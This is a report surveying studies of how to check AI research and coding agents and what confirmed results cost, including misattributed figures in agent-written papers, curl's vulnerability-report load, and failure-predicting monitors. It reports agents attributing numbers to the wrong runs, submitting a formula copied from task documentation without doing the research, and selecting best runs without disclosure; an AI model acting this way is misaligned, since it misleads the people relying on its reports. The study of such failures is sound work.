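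Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, examined papers from a benchmark in which nine agents each worked on 15 open research problems. The benchmark's judge had passed only 21 of the 135 papers as honest accounts of the work. The researchers traced 256 numerical claims from 18 of the papers by hand. About four in five of the unsupported numbers appeared in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. For example, a paper might report an accuracy figure that came from another model.

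A program that only looked for each reported number anywhere in the agent's files accepted 87–95% of the misattributed ones, which makes this simple check nearly useless. Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a stricter program that also tests whether the words around the number identify the right source. Of the 85 claims it certified, 78 (92%) were traceable. But it certified only about a quarter of all claims, and in both of the study's samples, people could trace most of the claims it left uncertified. The program is therefore useful for confirming claims, but a missing certification should not be treated as evidence of error. A language model given the same evidence confirmed more of the traceable claims, but it also accepted about three times as many misattributed ones.

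### Right answer, wrong reason

Every number in a paper can be correct and properly sourced while the explanation is wrong. Eulig (2026), in *Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested this with a simulated light detector buried in ice. Coding agents had to determine whether the arrival times of light could distinguish muons from electrons.

Three of the five agents that were free to choose their own measure made the same mistake. They calculated the fraction of light that arrived in the first fifth or quarter of each event's duration. At a distance of 10 metres, this fraction was 0.92 for electrons and 0.69 for muons, so the agents concluded that electrons produce a sharper initial burst.

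Their own data showed the opposite. In the first nanosecond, the detector received 37% of the light from a muon event but only 17% from an electron event. Electron events contained much more light, so a few late arrivals stretched their total duration, and most of the light fell into the first quarter of that time. The measure reflected the amount of light, and at 25 metres it no longer separated the particles.

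Eulig found the same kind of failure in 4 of 20 runs with Claude Opus 4.6 and 3 of 8 with two other models. In each of these runs, the agent's result held up in the conditions it presented as evidence, but its explanation contradicted its data or claimed more than it had tested. The study covers one simulated problem, so the failure rate may not apply elsewhere. All five agents that received the right measure used it correctly, which shows that the agents had the technical skill.

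Eulig proposes two tests. The first applies the agent's claim in slightly different conditions, which exposes explanations that are too broad and does not require a known answer. The second recalculates the result with a measure already known to work. This exposes the remaining mistakes, but it is possible only when somebody has already solved the problem.

### Substitutes for an oracle

**Review by models.** In MLR-Bench, model reviewers agreed with human experts about as closely as the experts agreed with one another. This supports using them to estimate what a referee would think, but a referee can be wrong about whether a result is true. Model reviewers also differ in how strict they are. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues re-graded 30 papers with a different model and harness, the new judge ranked the companies' agents in the same order but passed twice as many papers. A research group could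 use either judge to compare agents, but could not tell from either pass rate how many papers are sound.

Reviewers can still find specific mistakes. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to build benchmarks for other research agents, which is itself an open-ended task. A low score could mean that the benchmark is hard or that it is broken. AI reviewers found files that revealed the answers. They also found that the agent had cited a book chapter but had saved only a university home page for it.

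The reviewers could not supply a good idea of what to measure. Claude Opus 5 scored 98.0 out of 100 on the benchmark that the agent built alone, so the benchmark was too easy to be useful. With detailed human direction and selected sources, the agent built benchmarks on which Claude Opus 5 scored 65.9 and 84.4. A one-sentence brief helped less, and Claude Opus 5 scored 83.1 and 90.7 on the resulting benchmarks for the same two subjects. The comparison is rough because there was only one unaided run, and the agent chose its own subject for it.

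Rerunning an agent's code can expose an invented number or an accidental result, but not a faulty design. The energy-forecasting agent's code would produce the same 22.4% every time, so someone would have to repeat the study with a working neural network to expose the flaw. Even reruns are often impossible. In Ding and colleagues' survey, 83% of the systems released their code, but only 38% released the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run.

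Held-out data, which the agent has not seen, is a strong check on its predictions but not on how it made them. In one of Fei and colleagues' tasks, an agent was supposed to learn the solution to an equation from examples. Instead, it found the exact solution in the task's documentation and submitted that formula without ever opening the training data. Its predictions were almost perfect, although it had not done the research.

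New data also has to differ from the original data in a way that could reveal a flaw in the explanation. Eulig's agents would have passed a test on new events at 10 metres, where their measure worked, but events at 25 metres would have exposed the problem. Choosing what to vary requires knowing where the explanation might fail, which is part of what the research is meant to discover.

Held-out data also becomes a weaker check when it is used repeatedly. Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe a study in which agents made many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset, saying little or nothing about how they had selected it. After evaluators removed the selection that the task did not allow, little of the claimed improvement remained.

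**Unpublished human work.** Evaluators can give an agent a question that people have answered but not yet published, so that the agent can't have learned the answer in training. Alfaqeeh and colleagues summarise one such trial, which used unpublished conference submissions. The agents handled the engineering well but made little scientific progress, and the researchers behind those submissions rejected both of the agents' papers. However, two papers are a small sample, and the researchers might have preferred their own approach. The method also only lets evaluators grade an agent against work it can't see. An agent can't use it to check its own work on a new question, because there is no finished human study to compare with.

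### Slow checking by other people

A fair reply to much of this evidence is that human researchers have no quick way to check their results either. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite a program that recalculated about 250,000 published statistics in psychology and found at least one inconsistency in about half of the papers. Doctors have adopted treatments that randomised trials later overturned. Science works despite this because other people criticise results, try to use them and test them with different methods, sometimes for decades. On this view, it is unreasonable to expect an agent's paper to be reliable on the day it appears.

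The reply weakens any claim that agents are uniquely unreliable. Fei and colleagues' 800 runs include no human projects, so nobody knows how many of the 45 patterns a typical graduate student would show. Agents' work can even be easier to check, because agents can save every file and command. Alfaqeeh and colleagues could trace numbers to individual runs only because the benchmark had published all the agents' files, and human researchers rarely publish all of theirs.

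But slow checking works only if there are enough people to do it. On the day Alpöge released the Riemann proof, Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft of another proof by Alessandro Masullo. Readers using AI models reported problems within hours, as Torres describes, but someone still has to decide whether each problem is real and whether it can be fixed. OpenAI released 722 papers at once, and a sign error has since led it to retract three of the papers that had no Lean code. As with vulnerability reports, agents can produce results much faster than people can assess them.

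Using agents as critics would add reviewers, but perhaps not enough independent ones. Scientists catch one another's mistakes partly because they have different training, methods and interests. Three of Eulig's five agents separately chose the same misleading measure and gave the same wrong explanation for it. Copies of that model might well have agreed with the result if they had reviewed it.

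## What a missing check costs

The cost of an agent's run appears on a bill, but the cost of a result that somebody has confirmed is harder to see. Besides the work that produced the result, the user pays for four other things: attempts that fail, steps the agent takes after it has succeeded or no longer has a chance, automated checks, and human review. The accounting is simple:

cost per confirmed result = total spent on attempts and checks / results confirmed.

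If people review every report an agent produces, the same ratio can be written per report. Let *g* be the average cost of generating a report, including automated checks, and *h* the cost of reviewing one. Then

cost per confirmed result = (*g* + *h*) / precision.

Suppose a review takes half an hour and costs $36. A company replaces a thorough scan of its software with a much cheaper one that reports more:

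| | Thorough scan | Cheap scan |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the scan | $2,000 | $300 |
| Reports | 100 | 1,000 |
| Real flaws among them | 20 | 25 |
| Cost of review | $3,600 | $36,000 |
| Total cost | $5,600 | $36,300 |
| Cost per confirmed flaw | $280 | $1,452 |

The cheap scan finds five more flaws, but each one costs five times as much to confirm. Even if the scan were free, confirming flaws from the same reports would cost $1,440 each.

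These numbers are invented, but real ones can be more lopsided. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) quotes an estimate from Contrast Security, which sells security software. An AI scan of a business application with 1.8 million lines of code cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At 30 minutes each, reviewing them would cost $128,000 in labour, about 400 times the price of the scan. The company benefits if other people's AI scans look expensive to use, and its estimate assumes that someone reviews every finding. Reviewing only the 1,000 findings rated high severity would cost about $36,000.

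Independent figures for the cost of generating a warning are also low. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026) puts it at $1.77 for Claude Code and $2.93 for Codex. Reviewing a warning for half an hour at Contrast's rate would cost 12 to 20 times as much.

### A $50 run in a $20,000 search

In April, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw lets an attacker crash a machine over the network. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) reports that the run that found it cost under $50, but the whole search took about a thousand runs and cost just under $20,000.

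Carlini and colleagues write that the smaller figure "only makes sense with full hindsight". Their method gives each agent a different file to focus on, starting with the files a model rated most likely to contain bugs. The ratings improve the odds but don't show which run will succeed, so Anthropic had to pay for the other runs too. Another team could now repeat the discovery cheaply by sending an agent to the right file, but only because the search has already identified it.

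Attributing the full $20,000 to the OpenBSD flaw somewhat overstates what it cost to find, because the search also produced several dozen other findings. If there were 40, the average would be about $500 per finding, although the OpenBSD flaw was the most critical. But the $20,000 covers only the runs, not the human review that followed.

### What failed runs consume

Failed runs tend to use more tokens than successful ones. In *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface*, Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues (2026) tested seven harnesses and five models on one fixed task, which included applying a patch and opening a request to merge it. They inspected the repository afterwards instead of trusting the agents' reports. The median failed run used 181,806 input tokens, compared with 81,510 for the median completed run.

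They also measured the share of spending that produced no completed work. It was 12.9% when agents used a catalogue of tools supplied through the Model Context Protocol and 2.2% when they used an ordinary command line, although failures were equally common. A single expensive configuration can change such a figure a lot. The 12.9% had been above 40% before the researchers corrected a faulty credential in one set-up.

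On a varied set of tasks, difficulty could explain part of the gap, because agents take longer on hard tasks and fail them more often. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models four times on each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. There were 230 tasks that every model solved and 100 that every model failed. The models generally used more tokens on the tasks that all of them failed, but the increase was under 0.5 million tokens for GPT-5 and about 2 million for Kimi-K2. Since the tasks were the same, some of the extra tokens must come from how each model behaves when it is stuck. Bai and colleagues suggest that models have no reliable way to recognise a task they can't solve.

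Spending more on the same task didn't help much either. When Bai and colleagues ranked each model's four runs on a task by cost, accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest run to the next and then levelled off. In the more expensive runs, agents more often reopened and re-edited the same files. The models they tested are no longer current, but *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) also found no correlation between token use and success across 35 releases of one coding agent.

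*Where Do the Tokens Go?* (Lu and Chen, 2026) reports totals for vulnerability searches that include failed runs, so the cost per success can be calculated directly. Each agent had the same ten C or C++ programs, each with a known flaw, and succeeded if it produced an input that crashed the program.

| Agent | Model | Successes, out of 10 | Total cost | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 10 | $8.58 | $0.86 |
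| Codex | GPT-5.5 | 8 | $21.43 | $2.68 |
| EnIGMA | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 5 | $21.06 | $4.21 |
| Cybench | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 5 | $49.34 | $9.87 |

Three of the agents used the same model, yet their cost per success differed by a factor of 11. Lu and Chen suspect that EnIGMA and Cybench had to repeat work because they cut off old parts of their history, but each agent made only one attempt per task. The researchers also tried four methods of reducing costs. These methods preserved success at a lower total cost in only 24.4% of comparisons, partly because their own overhead could exceed what they saved.

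### Working past the answer

A successful run can also contain a lot of work that did not contribute to the result. In *Termination Lag*, Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026) saved the code after every step of agents' runs on SWE-bench, then tested each version with the hidden tests. In successful runs by their two main models, a median of 54% of Claude Haiku 5.5's steps and 36% of GPT-6 Luna's came after the code was already correct.

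Depending on the model and benchmark, agents spent 48–63% of these extra steps verifying their work and another 15–29% looking through the code. Much of this results directly from the missing check, because an agent that can't run the hidden tests has good reason to test its work in other ways. A perfect stopping signal could therefore save at most 35–60%, and a real one would save less. Later steps also take more compute, because the model rereads a longer history each time. Continuing can also undo correct work, and 1–8% of the runs that reached a correct version ended with a broken one. *Incident-Arena* (2026) likewise describes agents that undid a complete fix.

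Some waste has little to do with missing checks. Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?*, had a model mark text that the agent, Kimi-K3, did not need, such as padding, repeated information and second requests for the same file. They then deleted the marked text from the history and let the agent continue. On SWE-bench Verified, deleting 14–20% of what the agent had written so far left the share of solved tasks unchanged. In shorter tool-use tasks, however, deletions after the first turn cut the share solved from 75.3% to 65.6%.

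Zeng and colleagues count detours separately, because a detour can be a reasonable step that turns out to be useless. Most of the thousand OpenBSD runs were detours in this sense. Better writing habits can remove padding, but an agent can avoid detours only if it can tell early that an approach won't work.

### Paying to stop sooner

Stopping rules can cut the cost of hopeless runs, but a monitor that predicts failure adds its own cost and sometimes stops a run that would have succeeded. *StopLoss* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) accounts for both by dividing the total cost of runs and monitoring by the number of tasks still solved with the monitor in place.

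The StopLoss monitor uses small models trained on finished coding runs, with test results as labels, to predict failure from an agent's last three actions. The table compares it with large models asked to make the same judgement on 425 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The last column shows the cost relative to letting every run finish.

| Agent's model | Monitor | Cost of monitoring | Successful runs kept | Change in cost per solved task |
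|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | StopLoss | $0.44 | 99.0% | −4.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Sol | $33.20 | 91.8% | +116.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | StopLoss | $0.44 | 100.0% | +0.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Opus 5 | $127.13 | 95.7% | +34.7% |

Claude Opus 5 was the best predictor of failure in the study, but its judgements cost more than the work they prevented. StopLoss was cheap, but it did not stop any of the Claude Sonnet 4.6 runs.

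On harder tasks from SWE-bench Pro, StopLoss reduced the cost per solved task by 24.2% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 30.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. But with GPT-5.6 Luna, it kept only 104 of the 144 successful runs (72.2%). Total spending fell by about 45%, a saving of 1.6 times the original cost per solved task for each of the 40 successes lost. Anyone who values a solved task at more than that would have done better to let every run finish.

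Other studies report larger savings, but they measure different things. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026) saved 14.6–20.4% of all tokens with a monitor set to stop about 5% of the runs that would have succeeded. *Doomed from the Start* (2026) predicted failure from a model's internal activity, which most users of commercial models can't access. In its two best cases, it cut the tokens that agents generated by 60.2% and 54.9% while aiming to keep 90% of successes.

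*BAGEN* (2026) stopped a run when the model itself predicted that it could not finish. This saved 28–64% of the tokens spent on failed runs and lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. This method is the easiest of these to apply to an open-ended task, because a trained monitor like StopLoss needs many past runs that an oracle has already labelled. However, the forecast is useful only if the model can recognise failure, and agents on open-ended tasks often can't.

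### Review time at curl

Token counts leave out the time people spend on the work. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues, 2026) examines agent use by 404 engineers at the software company JetBrains and notes that the engineers' own time, which was not in the data, was the larger cost. The curl project is a better source on this cost because its lead developer writes about it regularly.

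In July 2025, Stenberg wrote that each vulnerability report occupied three or four people for 30 minutes to three hours each. That comes to 1.5 to 12 hours of work per report. Many of the reports at the time were worthless. In his slides, Stenberg describes one that named a nonexistent function and included an invented debugging session. Somebody still had to read such a report and look for the function before rejecting it.

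curl had offered rewards for vulnerability reports since 2019, and it ended the programme on 31 January 2026. Stenberg (2026), in *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, called this an attempt to reduce "terror reporting". By April the worthless reports had largely stopped, but reports were arriving about twice as fast as in 2025, according to Stenberg (2026) in *High-Quality Chaos*. Better AI tools probably explain more of the improvement than the end of the rewards, because maintainers of Firefox, git, the Linux kernel and many other projects told Stenberg that they had seen the same change.

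Accurate reports did not reduce the work. With 15–16% of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities, the curl project had to assess six or seven to confirm one. At the 2025 rate of effort, that is roughly 10 to 80 hours per confirmed vulnerability, though some of the other reports exposed ordinary bugs worth fixing. The figure may now be higher. In his October slides, Stenberg put the effort at "hours to days per issue" and added that better reports take longer to assess, while the fix is usually quick. A reviewer can sometimes reject a false report as soon as they find that the function it mentions doesn't exist, but when a report is detailed and technically correct, they have to decide whether the problem matters.

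Stenberg (2026), in *The pressure*, lists the steps for handling a reported flaw: verify it, judge its importance, write a patch, find out when the bug appeared, write a public advisory, and keep the reporter and the team informed. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *[Daniel's week] May 18, 2026* that curl received 18 reports on one day in May, as many as it used to get in two months. At the 2025 rate of hours per report, those 18 would have taken 27 to 216 hours of work.

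The maintainers then refused all vulnerability reports throughout July. Stenberg (2026), in *What the bliss taught us*, wrote that the break had gone fine and was possibly the project's best decision in a long while. The pause could have delayed the handling of a serious flaw, and Filippo Valsorda, who used to lead the security team for the Go programming language, had felt that it went too far. But Valsorda (2026), in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, conceded having no argument that handling such reports was the best way to protect users. Anyone can now run a model to find possible flaws, but the ability to tell which are real is scarce. Valsorda expects attackers to face the same problem.

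New findings in curl also tend to be less serious, so each confirmed vulnerability takes at least as much work as before, but fixing it usually prevents less harm. Some are still significant. Stenberg writes in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* that the maintainers brought October's release forward because of one such flaw and fixed 21 less serious ones with it.

The person who sends a report pays for the agent's attempts, but the maintainer spends time reviewing it. Cheaper attempts therefore encourage people to send more reports without giving maintainers more time to assess them.

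### Where checking is already cheap

Cheaper models and automated proofs could still reduce the cost, and they already have for memory errors in C and C++ programs, which a sanitizer makes easy to confirm. Carlini and colleagues report that Mozilla confirmed all 112 bugs that an earlier Claude model found in Firefox. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg, a widely used video library, cost roughly $10,000 in total and found several important flaws, and no false positives had appeared by April. These are Anthropic's figures about its own products, but Lu and Chen also report low costs, with the cheapest agent producing a crash for less than a dollar per program. That agent had an easier job than it would in a real search, since every program contained a flaw and the researchers specified where input entered the program.

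Checking each report also takes little effort when a program can test for the flaw's effect, as Antiproof's oracles do. This isn't true of access-control flaws until somebody has decided who should have access to what.

Maintainers can benefit if the reporter does the work of proving a bug. Stenberg says producing a proof of concept used to be a difficult part of that work and now takes "a prompt or two". Because curl is written in C and its developers already use sanitizers, it should be among the projects that gain most from easily produced proofs. Yet its maintainers still spend hours to days on a report, because they can't tell from a crash whether the bug is a vulnerability or how serious it is.
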